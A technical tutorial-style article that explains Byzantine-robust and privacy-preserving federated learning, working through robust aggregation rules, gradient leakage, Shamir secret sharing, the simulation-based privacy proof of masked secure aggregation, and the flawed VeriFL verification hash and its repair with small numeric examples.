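# Integrity and privacy in Byzantine-robust federated learning by secure multi-party computation: definitions, proofs and limits against colluding clients and a semi-honest server

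## Robust aggregation, private aggregation and the tools for combining them

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. The owners, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks, and a central server coordinates them. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) divides each round of training into four steps. The server broadcasts the model's current parameters. Each client uses its own data to compute an update, a vector of changes to those parameters. The server collects the updates and aggregates them, in the simplest case by adding them up. It then applies the aggregate to the global model. When there are many clients, the server picks a small subset for each round.

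In FedSGD, a client sends the gradient for one batch of examples, which is the direction in which the model's error grows fastest, while in FedAvg it takes several training steps on its own and sends the net change to the model. *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of deployment: cross-silo systems, typically with 2 to 100 organisations that stay online from round to round, and cross-device systems, with up to ten billion phones and sensors that may drop out at any time.

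In either case the raw data never leaves the client, so the server cannot check an update against the data used to compute it. The update may still reveal that data.

### A steered average and a leaked update

Suppose five clients each send a number to be averaged. The four honest clients send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, which total 4. The fifth wants the average to be −10, which requires a total of −50, so it sends −54. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that the same attack works on any weighted sum. If the server combines updates V₁, …, Vₙ with non-zero weights λ₁, …, λₙ, the last client can force any result U by sending (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁)/λₙ. The proof assumes that this client knows everyone else's update. Without that knowledge, a client would miss the exact target but could still ruin the average by sending a large enough value.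 A Byzantine participant is one that may behave in any way, and "malicious client" means the same thing here.

A robust rule combines the updates in a way that limits such influence. The median of the five numbers is 1.0, and it stays 1.0 whatever the fifth client sends. *Giskard* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) adopts a general definition, under which a rule tolerates f malicious clients out of n if, for every group of n − f updates, the squared distance between the rule's output and the group's mean is at most a constant κ times the group's average squared spread. The honest group above has mean 1.0 and average squared spread 0.005. An output of −10 lies at squared distance 121, which is 24,200 times the spread. An attacker could make that ratio arbitrarily large by sending a more extreme update, so the average does not satisfy the definition for any κ. The definition limits the harm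 in proportion to how much the honest clients disagree, but does not rule it out. Theory has trailed practice here, and MultiKrum, a widely used rule that keeps the updates closest to their neighbours, was not proved robust until 2026, in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026).

Anyone who can read a client's update, including the server, may be able to recover training data from it. The simplest case involves a neuron in the first layer of a network that computes a weighted sum of the input x, adds a bias, and passes the result on if it is positive (a ReLU neuron). For a single training example, the gradient with respect to the neuron's weights is c·x and the gradient with respect to its bias is c, where c measures how sensitive the error is to that neuron. If x = (0.2, 0.7, 0.5) and c = −0.3, the client's update contains (−0.06, −0.21, −0.15) and −0.3. Dividing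 the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers x exactly.

In a batch, the examples' contributions to the gradient add up, so the division works only for a neuron that a single example activates. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) gets round this by subtracting each recovered example's contribution from the gradient, which leaves other neurons with a single example, and repeating the process. A server that only observed honest training recovered 94 to 100 per cent of batches of up to 128 ImageNet photographs, provided the network's first layer was fully connected with ReLU neurons. Several local training steps do not necessarily blur the update enough to prevent reconstruction. In *SOMP*'s (2026) experiments with the language model GPT-2 and film reviews, text reconstructed after ten local passes over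 the data still scored 95.3 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, which measures the words two texts share.

In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, however, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that search for an input whose gradient matches the observed one, and judged that such image reconstruction "appears improbable in modern, performance-optimized configurations", even when the batch is a single image. They excluded closed-form attacks like the division above and attackers with learned knowledge of the clients' data, and they leave open whether the finding applies to data other than images. The results therefore do not contradict each other, because how much an update leaks depends on the network, the data and the attack. This dependence makes it hard to decide whether sharing updates is safe. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in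 which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The project went no further after the national privacy regulator concluded that the local model weights might expose patients' data to the other participant. Hiding the update cryptographically avoids having to settle which attacks work on which networks.

### Why the remedies conflict

Secure aggregation, the standard way to hide updates, is a protocol that reveals to the server the sum of the clients' updates and nothing else about the individual updates. Typically, each client adds random masks to its update, and the masks cancel in the sum. To the server, a single masked update looks like "a uniformly random vector that could correspond to any point" (So, Güler and Avestimehr, 2020, *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning*).

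Applied to the five numbers, secure aggregation gives the server −50. That total could come from four honest clients and one saboteur who sent −54, or from five clients who each sent −10. The server therefore cannot take a median, drop an outlier or even tell whether there is one. Robust rules may compare the updates with each other, test each one by itself or score it against a reference, but all of them have to examine individual updates, which the masks are designed to hide. *Perfect Privacy for Discriminator-Based Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (Xia, Hofmeister and colleagues, 2025) calls this conflict an "inherent tension".

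In local differential privacy, each client adds random noise to its update before sending it in the clear. The noise makes honest updates differ more from one another, so a malicious update is harder to detect. Touat and colleagues point to impossibility results that bound how much privacy, robustness and accuracy this approach can provide together.

The remaining option is to compute the robust rule on hidden updates. This can be done with secure multi-party computation, a branch of cryptography in which several parties, each with a private input, exchange messages until they hold the value of an agreed function of all the inputs, and learn nothing more. It has been practical for some tasks for years. *An Introduction to Secret-Sharing-Based Secure Multiparty Computation* (Escudero, 2022) mentions a study of the gender pay gap across companies in Boston that used it. The function could in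 principle be any robust rule, but the overhead depends heavily on the operations the rule uses. Additions add almost none and multiplications add some, while sorting and comparing, which the median and similar rules rely on, add a lot. The choice of rule and the design of the protocol therefore depend on each other.

### Whom the protocol must withstand

A claim that a protocol is secure must specify the adversary. A *semi-honest* party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, stresses that this is a weak adversary. A protocol proved secure against semi-honest behaviour may break completely if a party merely picks its random numbers in a non-random way. A *malicious* party may do anything. Most protocols for federated learning assume a semi-honest server and some malicious clients.

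A malicious client can follow the cryptographic protocol but submit a poisoned update, or it can send malformed messages within the protocol. Cryptography can prevent or repair the second kind of cheating, but it cannot stop a client from choosing its own input. Protection against poisoned updates therefore depends entirely on the robust aggregation rule that the protocol computes.

Proofs usually assume *static* corruption, in which the adversary chooses which parties to corrupt before the protocol starts and cannot change that choice later. The corrupted parties may *collude* by pooling all they have seen and coordinating what they send. Collusion matters for robustness even without cryptography. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the rule that selects the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others survives one malicious client but fails against two. For example,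 if three honest clients send 1 and two attackers send −99 and −24, the total is 3·25² + 75² = 7,500 for −24 and 25² + 100² = 10,625 for each honest update, so the rule selects −24.

Privacy guarantees differ in whether they cover collusion between the server and clients. The protocol of So and colleagues protects an update from the server and from up to T colluding clients, but collusion between the server and clients is outside its scope. Xia and colleagues allow the server to collude with up to t clients. The two guarantees are worded similarly, but the second is considerably stronger because a semi-honest server colluding with a few clients has messages from both ends of the protocol.

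*Dropouts* are honest clients whose connections fail, and a protocol has to finish without them. It also has to handle a slow client whose message arrives after the other parties have assumed that client had dropped out.

Most guarantees also allow for a small chance of failure. The *security parameter*, usually written κ, sets the strength of the cryptography, such as the length of a key, and all parties run in time polynomial in κ. A probability μ(κ) is *negligible* if, for every positive polynomial p, μ(κ) < 1/p(κ) once κ is large enough. For example, 2^(−κ) is negligible, and it stays below κ^(−10) from κ = 59 onward. The function κ^(−10) is not negligible, because an adversary who can make κ^10 attempts, which is a polynomial number, would expect to succeed about once.

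Secrecy can be perfect or computational. Two distributions are *perfectly indistinguishable* if they are identical, so that no amount of computing can tell a sample of one from a sample of the other. They are *computationally indistinguishable* if every polynomial-time algorithm that tries to tell them apart gives each answer with the same probability on both, up to a negligible difference. For example, suppose a client masks an integer x from 0 to 10 by adding a uniformly random integer r from the same range and keeping the remainder after division by 11. The result is uniform whatever x was, so the hiding is perfect. In practical secure aggregation, the client instead uses a pseudorandom generator to stretch a short random seed into a long sequence of masks. This hiding is only computational, because an adversary with unlimited time could try every seed.

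### From real numbers to a finite field

The perfect mask in that example depends on having finitely many remainders. No uniform distribution exists over all the real numbers, and a mask drawn from any other distribution reveals some information about the value it hides. Model updates consist of real numbers, so before using any of these techniques, clients must encode them in a *finite field*: the integers 0 to p − 1 for a prime p, with addition and multiplication modulo p. Because p is prime, division by any element except 0 is also possible.

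So and colleagues convert real numbers to field elements by random rounding. For a whole number q, a client rounds each coordinate x to one of the two neighbouring multiples of 1/q, choosing the nearer one with the higher probability. If q = 4 and x = 0.37, then qx = 1.48, so the client rounds down to 1/4 with probability 0.52 and up to 2/4 with probability 0.48. The expected result is 0.52 × 0.25 + 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.37, so the rounding adds noise but no bias, as the convergence proof requires. The variance is at most 1/(4q²) per coordinate, so a larger q means less noise. The client then multiplies the rounded value by q to get an integer, and represents a negative integer −a by p − a. Decoding leaves values below (p − 1)/2 unchanged and subtracts p from the rest. With p = 11, the field elements 0 to 4 stay the same and 5 to 10 become −6 to −1.

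The scheme fails if a result leaves this range. With p = 11, the sum 3 + 4 gives 7, which decodes as −4. To prevent this wrap-around in squared distances, So and colleagues require q² times the squared distance between any two rounded updates to stay below (p − 1)/2. A finer grid therefore requires a larger field. The condition must also hold for malicious updates. Modulo 11, an integer update at distance 5 from an honest one has squared distance 25, which reduces to 3, so it appears closer than an update at distance 2, whose squared distance is 4. Either the protocol must check that updates are of bounded size, or its proof must assume it.

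### Shamir secret sharing

Secret sharing lets a group hold a number that none of its members knows. In Shamir's scheme, the owner of a secret s picks a random polynomial of degree T over the field, with constant term s, and gives each party a share, which is the polynomial's value at a different non-zero point. Any T + 1 shares determine the polynomial and therefore s, while T shares reveal nothing about s.

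Let p = 11, let the secret be s = 4, and let T = 1, so that the polynomial is a line. If the owner draws the slope 3, the line is 4 + 3θ, and clients 1 to 5 receive its values modulo 11 at θ = 1, …, 5, which are 7, 10, 2, 5 and 8. Clients 1 and 2 together can compute the slope, 10 − 7 = 3, and then the secret, 7 − 3 = 4. Client 2 alone knows only that s + 2a = 10 modulo 11, where a is the unknown slope. Each possible secret from 0 to 10 fits exactly one slope (secret 0 needs slope 5, secret 1 needs slope 10), and all slopes were equally likely, so client 2 learns nothing about s from its share. This is perfect secrecy, which requires no assumption about computing power. For an update with many coordinates, the client shares each coordinate separately.

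Suppose now that a second client shares the secret −1, which the field represents as 10, with the line 10 + 5θ. Each party can add the two shares it holds, or multiply them, without talking to anyone:

| Party (θ) | Share of 4 | Share of −1 | Sum of shares | Product of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| 5 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 5 |
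| Polynomial | 4 + 3θ | 10 + 5θ | 3 + 8θ | 7 + 6θ + 4θ² |

The sums lie on the line 3 + 8θ, and any two parties can still recover its constant term, 4 + (−1) = 3. Secure aggregation follows almost directly. Every client secret-shares its update with all the others, each party adds up the shares it holds and sends one total per coordinate to the server, and the server reconstructs the sum of the updates without seeing any individual update.

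The products also have the right constant term, 7, which decodes as −4 = 4 × (−1). But the polynomial now has degree 2, so recovering 7 takes three shares. A line through the first two products, 6 and 2, would give the wrong value, 10, at θ = 0. In general, multiplying two sharings of degree T produces one of degree 2T, and a further multiplication raises the degree again. Once the degree reaches the number of parties, their shares do not determine the result. Protocols must either reduce the degree, which requires extra messages, or use only rules with few successive multiplications. A squared distance between updates needs just one, since the parties can subtract their shares locally and then square.

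Products have a second drawback. The polynomial 7 + 6θ + 4θ² is the product of two lines, not a random polynomial with constant term 7. Anyone who sees all five product shares can factor it and learn each line up to a constant factor, which is more than the product of the secrets. Before revealing the result, the parties should therefore add shares of a random polynomial of the same degree with constant term 0. This re-randomisation leaves the constant term unchanged and makes the other coefficients random.

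Now suppose client 3 lies about its share of the secret 4, reporting 6 instead of 2. The server receives 7, 10, 6, 5, 8. The line 4 + 3θ still passes through four of the five points. Any other line crosses this one at most once, so it can pass through at most two of the points, one correct share and the false one. The server looks for the line through at least four points, finds 4 + 3θ, recovers the secret and learns which client lied. This is the principle of *Reed–Solomon decoding*, which has algorithms much faster than trying out lines.

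Two liars can prevent the server from recovering the secret. If clients 3 and 4 both answer 7, the constant line 7 passes through shares 1, 3 and 4, the true line passes through shares 1, 2 and 5, and the server cannot tell whether the secret is 7 or 4. In general, n shares of a polynomial of degree k withstand a wrong shares and d missing ones if 2a + d < n − k, a condition that Roy Chowdhury and colleagues state in terms of the number of shares needed for reconstruction. A wrong share counts twice because the server does not know which share is wrong. Five shares of a line can therefore tolerate one lie and one dropout together, while five shares of a product, which has degree 2, can tolerate one lie but no dropout. A protocol that decodes a product of two sharings of degree T needs n ≥ 2a + d + 2T + 1, so for a fixed number of clients, tolerating more liars, dropouts or colluding clients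 leaves less room for the other two.

### Commitments and verifiable sharing

Error correction handles parties who misreport good shares, but it assumes that the owner of the secret dealt good shares. A malicious client may hand out five values that do not lie on a line, so that different subsets of parties reconstruct different secrets. *Verifiable secret sharing* lets each recipient check that its share is consistent with everyone else's. A common method, due to Feldman, uses *commitments*, values that bind the client to its polynomial without openly stating the coefficients. For the line 4 + 3θ, the client could work modulo 23, where the powers of 2 repeat with period 11, and publish 2⁴ = 16 and 2³ = 8. Client 2, holding the share 10, computes 2¹⁰ = 12 and compares it with 16 × 8² = 12, so the share passes. A false share of 9 would give 2⁹ = 6 and fail. With realistic primes, no known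 method recovers the exponent from such a power in reasonable time, so the hiding is computational. It is also incomplete, because anyone who suspects that the secret is 4 can compute 2⁴ and compare. Xia and colleagues avoid commitments for this part. In their method, the client shares the secret through a polynomial in two variables and the recipients check their pieces against one another, which requires more communication but keeps the secrecy perfect. Neither method checks the secret itself, so a malicious client can still produce valid shares of a poisoned update, as So and colleagues note.

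The first goal for a protocol built from these parts is integrity, which means that whatever the malicious clients do, the protocol outputs what its specification prescribes, except with negligible probability. The second is privacy by simulation, which means that an efficient algorithm, the simulator, can produce something indistinguishable from everything the corrupted parties saw, using only the information the definition permits them to have.

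## Secure aggregation of a sum: how privacy is defined and proved by simulation

Privacy by simulation is easiest to follow in a protocol that computes only a sum. Many later protocols build on such a protocol from a group at Google. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues developed it in steps in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016), but deferred the formal proofs. They gave the central proof in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017). Their application was a phone keyboard that predicts the next word. Common models for this task have a parameter for each word in the vocabulary, and its gradient is non-zero only if the user has typed that word. Anyone who reads a single update can therefore list the words its owner typed recently, whereas the sum of many updates shows only that somebody in the group typed them.

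### Masks that cancel

Every pair of clients agrees on a random mask. The lower-numbered client adds the mask to its input and the other subtracts it. Suppose three clients hold the inputs 5, 9 and 20 and calculate modulo 100. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 40, clients 1 and 3 share 70, and clients 2 and 3 share 15.

| Client | Input | Masks | Value sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | + 40 + 70 | 15 |
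| 2 | 9 | − 40 + 15 | 84 |
| 3 | 20 | − 70 − 15 | 35 |

The server adds 15, 84 and 35 to get 134, which modulo 100 is 34, the sum of the inputs. Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel. Honest inputs must lie between 0 and 33 so that three of them cannot add up to 100 or more and wrap around.

A real update may have millions of coordinates, and exchanging a mask of that length with every other client would take too much communication. Each pair of clients therefore agrees on a short seed for a pseudorandom generator, using Diffie–Hellman key agreement, which works even though every message passes through the server. For example, with powers of 2 modulo 23, as in the earlier commitments, client 1 draws the secret exponent 3 and publishes 2³ = 8, while client 2 draws 5 and publishes 2⁵ = 9. Client 1 computes 9³ = 16, client 2 computes 8⁵ = 16, and both hash this common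 value into a seed. The server sees only 8 and 9. For realistic sizes, cryptographers make the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption that no efficient algorithm, given the two published powers, can tell the seed from a random string.

### Dropouts and late messages

Suppose client 3 loses its connection after agreeing on masks but before sending its value. The server then holds 15 + 84 = 99, which still includes the masks 70 and 15. It could request the seeds that clients 1 and 2 share with client 3, but if one of them dropped out before answering, the server would need another round of requests, and each further dropout could require one more. To avoid this, each client gives every other client a Shamir share of its secret exponent before any masked values are sent. From any t shares, where t is one more than the degree of the polynomial, the server can rebuild client 3's exponent, recompute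 both masks and obtain 99 − 85 = 14.

This repair can reveal a client's input. Client 3 may only have been slow. If its value, 35, arrives after the server has recovered the masks, the server can add 85 to it and obtain the input, 20. The server can get this information by accident while following the protocol.

Bonawitz and colleagues therefore added a second mask, the self-mask, whose seed each client draws alone and secret-shares with the others. With self-masks of 30, 60 and 50, the three clients send 45, 44 and 85. The server then states which clients have survived, and the survivors hand over their shares of each survivor's self-mask seed and of each dropout's exponent. An honest client never releases both kinds of share for the same client. If everyone survives, the server computes 45 + 44 + 85 − 140, which is 34 modulo 100. If client 3's value comes too late, the server computes 45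 + 44 − 90 − 85, which is 14 modulo 100. From the late value it can get only 85 + 85 = 70 modulo 100, which is client 3's input plus a self-mask that the server cannot recover.

Each client also needs a second Diffie–Hellman key pair to encrypt the shares it sends through the server. If the client used one pair for both purposes, the server could use a dropped client's exponent to decrypt the shares of that client's self-mask seed, and the late message would be readable again.

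The protection places a modest burden on clients. With 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit coordinates, Bonawitz and colleagues calculated that each client transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. Most of the increase comes from the larger modulus, since a sum of 1,024 such numbers can take 26 bits. Dropouts add a lot of work for the server, which has to recompute the masks between every missing client and every remaining one. In a prototype with 500 clients and 100,000 coordinates, the server needed 2 seconds of computing time when no clients dropped out and 143 seconds when 30 per cent did.

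### What the server and client 3 learn together

Now suppose all three clients survive and client 3 colludes with the server. The server has removed the self-masks, so the pair can work from the values in the table. Client 3 knows its two masks, 70 and 15. Subtracting 70 from client 1's value leaves 45, which is client 1's input plus the mask that the two honest clients share. Subtracting 15 from client 2's value leaves 69, which is client 2's input minus that mask. Adding the two results gives 14.

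The pair can learn nothing more about the inputs of clients 1 and 2 than their sum, 14. If client 1's input were a, the unknown mask would have to be 45 − a and client 2's input 14 − a. A guess of 0 for a requires a mask of 45, a guess of 14 requires 31, and the true value, 5, requires 40. All masks were equally likely, so what the pair has seen favours no guess over another. The pair could in any case have found the sum by subtracting client 3's own input from the published total, 34 − 20 = 14.

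This argument covers three numbers and truly random masks. In the full protocol, the server and client 3 also hold public keys, ciphertexts and shares, and a pseudorandom generator produces the masks. A privacy guarantee must cover anything an efficient algorithm could extract from all of this combined.

### The definition

"Learning nothing" is hard to define directly. Lindell gives the example of an adversary that already knows an encrypted message is in English. After seeing the ciphertext, it can state a true fact about the message, but it did not learn that fact from the ciphertext. Cryptographers therefore compare how well the adversary can do with the ciphertext and without it. If it can do equally well in both cases, it has learned nothing from the ciphertext.

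The proof uses simulation to show that someone without the ciphertext can do as well as an adversary who has it. That person encrypts a string of zeros and runs the adversary's algorithm on the result. If the algorithm did noticeably better on the real ciphertext, it could be used to tell the two encryptions apart, which a secure encryption scheme rules out.

For protocols, the simulator simulates a party's *view*, which consists of its input, its random choices and all the messages it received. The simulator is given the party's input and output, because the party is supposed to learn its output. Lindell's definition for semi-honest parties requires an efficient simulator whose result is computationally indistinguishable from the real view.

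If the function is random, the definition has to compare the view and all the outputs jointly. Lindell gives the example of a protocol that should give each of two parties an independent random sample of some data but gives both the same sample. A simulator could reproduce each view separately, yet each party would know what the other had received. A sum is deterministic, so it is enough to require separately that the output is correct except with negligible probability and that a simulator exists for each view.

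Bonawitz and colleagues apply this idea to a server that pools its view with those of several clients. Let C be the set of colluding parties, made up of the server and fewer than t clients. Let D record which clients dropped out and when. If at least t masked inputs arrived, let z be the sum of the honest clients' inputs among them; otherwise z is empty. The theorem guarantees a single efficient simulator SIM such that, for all inputs x and every pattern of dropouts D,

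REAL_C(x, D) ≈ SIM_C(x_C, z, D).

REAL_C is the joint view of the colluding parties in a real run, x_C contains only the colluding clients' inputs, and ≈ means computational indistinguishability. The same simulator must work for all inputs, so it cannot have the honest clients' inputs built in, and its only information about them is z.

The simulator needs z because anyone who holds the server's view can compute the sum from it. The algorithm that tries to distinguish the simulated view from the real one may be given all the inputs, so it could add up the simulated values, remove the masks and check whether the honest clients' contribution is 14. Without z, the simulator would have to guess this number and would be right one time in a hundred, and far less often for a long vector. Giving it the sum does not weaken the privacy guarantee, since the server is meant to learn the sum anyway.

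If only clients collude, the simulator does not need z, because clients receive keys, encrypted shares and lists of survivors, none of which depends on the other clients' inputs. The simulation is perfect however many clients collude.

### The hybrid argument

The real view depends on every honest input, while the simulated view depends only on their sum. To show that no efficient algorithm can tell the two views apart, Bonawitz and colleagues connect them through a chain of intermediate distributions, called hybrids, each differing from the previous one in one respect. An algorithm's chance of telling the two ends apart is at most the sum of its chances at the individual steps. If there are polynomially many steps and one negligible bound covers them all, the total is also negligible. Shoup (2006), in *Sequences of Games*, recommends this kind of structure for proofs that might otherwise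 be "nearly impossible to verify". The intermediate distributions may still use the individual honest inputs, but the last one must depend only on their sum.

The chain begins with the encrypted shares that honest clients send one another through the server. The first change replaces the encryption keys these clients agreed on with random keys. No efficient algorithm can detect this under the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption. The second change replaces the contents of the ciphertexts with zeros. This also goes undetected if the encryption scheme is secure, because nobody without the key can then tell encryptions of two chosen messages apart. The honest clients still send the correct shares at the end of the protocol, so the server's result does not change.

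The proof next considers the honest clients who dropped out before their masked input arrived. Nobody releases further shares of their self-mask seeds, so the colluding clients hold only the shares they received at the start, which number fewer than t. By the secrecy of Shamir's scheme, these shares have exactly the same distribution as shares of zero, so the proof replaces them with shares of zero. The seed now affects the view only through the output of the pseudorandom generator. Because the generator is secure, the proof can replace that output with a uniformly random mask. An input plus a uniform mask is uniform, so the proof can then remove the input without changing the distribution.

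If fewer than t masked inputs arrived, the unmasking never takes place, so the same three changes apply to all the honest clients. The simulation is then complete, and the colluding parties have learned nothing about the honest inputs. In the formal model, a client that drops out stops sending altogether, so the late message that motivated the self-mask cannot occur. The argument still covers such a message, because it carries a self-mask whose seed the server cannot recover. *Armadillo* (2025), a later secure aggregation protocol, includes late messages in its model and separates honest clients whose messages arrive in time from those whose messages arrive after the server has stopped waiting.

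The honest survivors need a different treatment because the server learns their self-masks, so only the pairwise masks protect them. The colluding clients hold fewer than t shares of each survivor's mask exponent, and the other clients release no more, so the proof can again replace the real shares with shares of zero. It must do this before it applies the Diffie–Hellman assumption to the pairwise masks. That step takes any algorithm that distinguishes agreed seeds from random ones and uses it to build a second algorithm that breaks the assumption. The second algorithm receives the public powers and a candidate seed but not the exponents, so it could not produce a view that contained true shares of them.

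After handling the shares, the proof picks one honest survivor and replaces the seeds that client has in common with each other honest survivor by random ones, which the Diffie–Hellman assumption justifies. It then replaces the masks generated from those seeds by uniform values, which the security of the generator justifies. Doing this for one client is enough, because every other honest survivor then has an independent uniform mask. Their masked inputs are therefore uniform, and the chosen client's masked input is the value that makes the total correct.

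The last change replaces the honest inputs with arbitrary values that sum to z. It needs no assumption, because uniform masks that cancel hide everything except the sum. In the three-client example, the simulator is given client 3's input, 20, and the honest sum, 14. It might choose 63 and 51, which sum to 14 modulo 100. The values 15 and 84 that the server received from clients 1 and 2 result from the true inputs if the mask is 40, and from 63 and 51 if the mask is 82. Each of these masks has probability 1/100. Since the final distribution depends only on x_C, z and D, an algorithm given these can sample from it, and that algorithm is the simulator.

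The steps that rely on secret sharing and uniform masks would hold against an adversary with any amount of computing power, but the other steps would not. A server with unlimited computing power could calculate every client's exponent from its public key and recompute all the pairwise masks. Since it already has the survivors' self-masks, it could then read each update.

### What the threshold does

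Both replacements of real shares with shares of zero require fewer than t colluding clients. With t, the colluding parties could reconstruct every client's self-mask seed and exponent, and no update would remain hidden.

The threshold t also sets the minimum number of inputs in the sum, because the server proceeds only if at least t masked inputs have arrived. If n_C clients collude, at least t − n_C of those inputs come from honest clients. The privacy theorem does not require this number to be large. Suppose t = 2 in the three-client example and client 2 drops out. The server and client 3 then learn client 1's input, 5. The theorem still holds, because z is now 5 and the simulator receives it. Setting t = 3 would prevent this, but a single dropout would then stop the protocol.

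Larger groups can tolerate more colluding clients and dropouts. If the server may collude with clients, Bonawitz and colleagues recommend a threshold t just above two thirds of the clients, which also satisfies the stricter condition they need against a server that lies about dropouts. With 1,000 clients, t is 667. The protocol can withstand 333 colluding clients and finish despite 333 dropouts, and the honest clients' sum covers at least 334 updates.

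### Malicious clients and false inputs

In the theorem, colluding clients pool their views but otherwise follow the protocol. Bonawitz and colleagues have a second theorem for participants that deviate from it. This theorem assumes an idealised hash function and a stronger version of the Diffie–Hellman assumption, which is needed because malicious clients may publish specially constructed keys. *Armadillo* contains a proof for the mixed case, in which a semi-honest server colludes with malicious clients. These clients may see the honest clients' messages, through the server, before sending their own.

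The second theorem of Bonawitz and colleagues also concerns only the privacy of honest inputs. A malicious client can still deal inconsistent shares or return false ones during unmasking, which can distort the sum or prevent the server from computing one. It can also follow the protocol but choose a different input. Leaving the self-masks aside, client 3 might add 40 to its input and send 75 instead of 35, so that the server obtains 74 instead of 34. The altered input lies outside the permitted range of 0 to 33, but the server cannot detect this, because under a random mask 75 is exactly as likely as 35. Adding 90 instead would lower the total by 10, because the calculation is modulo 100.

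Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged this. They proposed rerunning the protocol with other clients if the result was obviously malformed, but conceded that a client that merely doubled its true values would be hard to catch. Clients could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that their inputs lie in the right range without revealing those inputs, but in 2017 a single such proof would have required more resources than the entire protocol.

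A stronger privacy theorem of the same type would not help, because the usual definitions of secure computation treat whatever a malicious party submits as its input. Guo (2022), in *Fixing Issues and Achieving Maliciously Secure Verifiable Aggregation in "VeriFL"*, therefore places poisoned inputs outside the scope of secure computation, and warns that crafted inputs can make the sum wrap around the modulus even in a protocol proved secure against malicious parties. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) lists resistance to malicious clients as a separate requirement, meaning that they must not be able to move the result significantly away from the sum of the honest clients' inputs. The protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues does not meet this requirement even with one malicious client, because client 3 can add any number to its input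 without being detected.

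## VeriFL: a privacy proof that failed and its repair

Masks hide the updates from the server, but they also prevent clients from checking the server's arithmetic, so a compromised server could announce any sum. *Verifiable aggregation* gives clients a test that a false sum fails. It protects them against the server, which is separate from integrity against malicious clients. *VeriFL* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2020) added such a test to masked aggregation. The test relied on a hash that clients can add up, and this hash turned out to leak information about the updates.

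### A hash that adds up

A hash function turns a long input into a short value. If the hash is *linearly homomorphic*, combining the hashes of two vectors gives the hash of their sum. It must also be collision-resistant, which means no efficient algorithm can find two different vectors with the same hash.

The powers modulo 23 used in the earlier commitments give a small example. For a vector (x₁, x₂) with coordinates modulo 11, let the hash be 2^x₁ × 3^x₂ modulo 23. One client's update, (4, 1), has the hash 16 × 3 = 48, which is 2 modulo 23. A second client's update, (3, 2), has the hash 8 × 9 = 72, which is 3. The product of the two hashes is 6. If the server announces the true sum, (7, 3), the clients compute 13 × 4 = 52, which is also 6, and accept. If it announces (7, 4), they get 18 and reject.

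Numbers this small are not safe. Since 3 = 2⁸ modulo 23, adding 8 to the first coordinate and subtracting 1 from the second leaves the hash unchanged, so the false sum (4, 2) also passes. In a large group with randomly chosen bases, finding such a relation is as hard as recovering an exponent from a power.

The hash is a single group element no matter how many coordinates the update has, so the check adds little communication. In VeriFL, clients used commitments and secret shares to hide their hashes while the server computed the sum, and revealed the hashes in a later verification phase.

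### What the hashes gave away

On 20 May 2022 the VeriFL group, with help from Jinhyun So, found an error in its security proof. Guo explained the error that August. The hash involves no randomness, so the same input always has the same hash. If a client's input x is a single number, 0 or 1, and its hash is 2^x, then the hash is 1 or 2, and anyone who sees it knows the input. As with Feldman's commitments, an adversary can test a guess without recovering the exponent. An update with 20 coordinates, each 0 or 1, has only about a million possible values to try. Most real updates have far too many for an adversary to try them all.

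The simulation proof fails for the same reason. If two honest clients hold the inputs 0 and 1 between them, the simulator receives only the sum, 1, but must produce each client's hash. The hashes are 1 and 2 if the first client holds the 0, and 2 and 1 if the second does. The simulator can only guess, and half the time it will guess wrong, which an algorithm that knows the inputs will detect. The commitments postpone the problem, since the simulator can commit to anything during aggregation, but it must produce the hashes when the verification phase begins.

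Guo doesn't describe an attack on the updates of a real model, but verification data has leaked such updates elsewhere. In *VerSA*, Hahn, Kim and colleagues (2023) attacked the verification mechanism of earlier work and recovered 98 per cent of the encrypted local models within 21 hours. According to Zhou (2026), in *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning*, their replacement also has known problems.

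### Commit, publish, unmask

Guo's repair hashes the masked updates. Each client first draws a self-mask seed, as in the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues. It commits to this seed and to the secret exponent used to derive its pairwise masks, and secret-shares both so that the other clients can open the commitments if it drops out. It then sends the server its masked update and the hash of that masked update. The server returns the masked sum and all the hashes to the clients.

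Before opening anything, the clients sign the lists of hashes, commitments and surviving clients that they received. A client continues only if at least t clients, itself included, have signed the same lists. The clients then open the survivors' seeds and the dropouts' exponents. Each client checks these against the commitments and itself removes the masks from the sum.

Suppose the clients with inputs 0 and 1 use self-masks of 3 and 1 and share a pairwise mask of 4. Modulo 11, they send 0 + 3 + 4 = 7 and 1 + 1 − 4 = 9, with hashes 2⁷ = 13 and 2⁹ = 6 modulo 23. The masked sum is 7 + 9 = 5, and it passes the check because 2⁵ and 13 × 6 both equal 9 modulo 23. Subtracting the self-masks gives the true sum, 5 − 3 − 1 = 1. Even an adversary who knows the self-masks cannot tell which client holds the 1, because the pairwise mask still hides both inputs. The simulator can now produce convincing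 hashes by drawing random vectors as the masked updates and hashing them.

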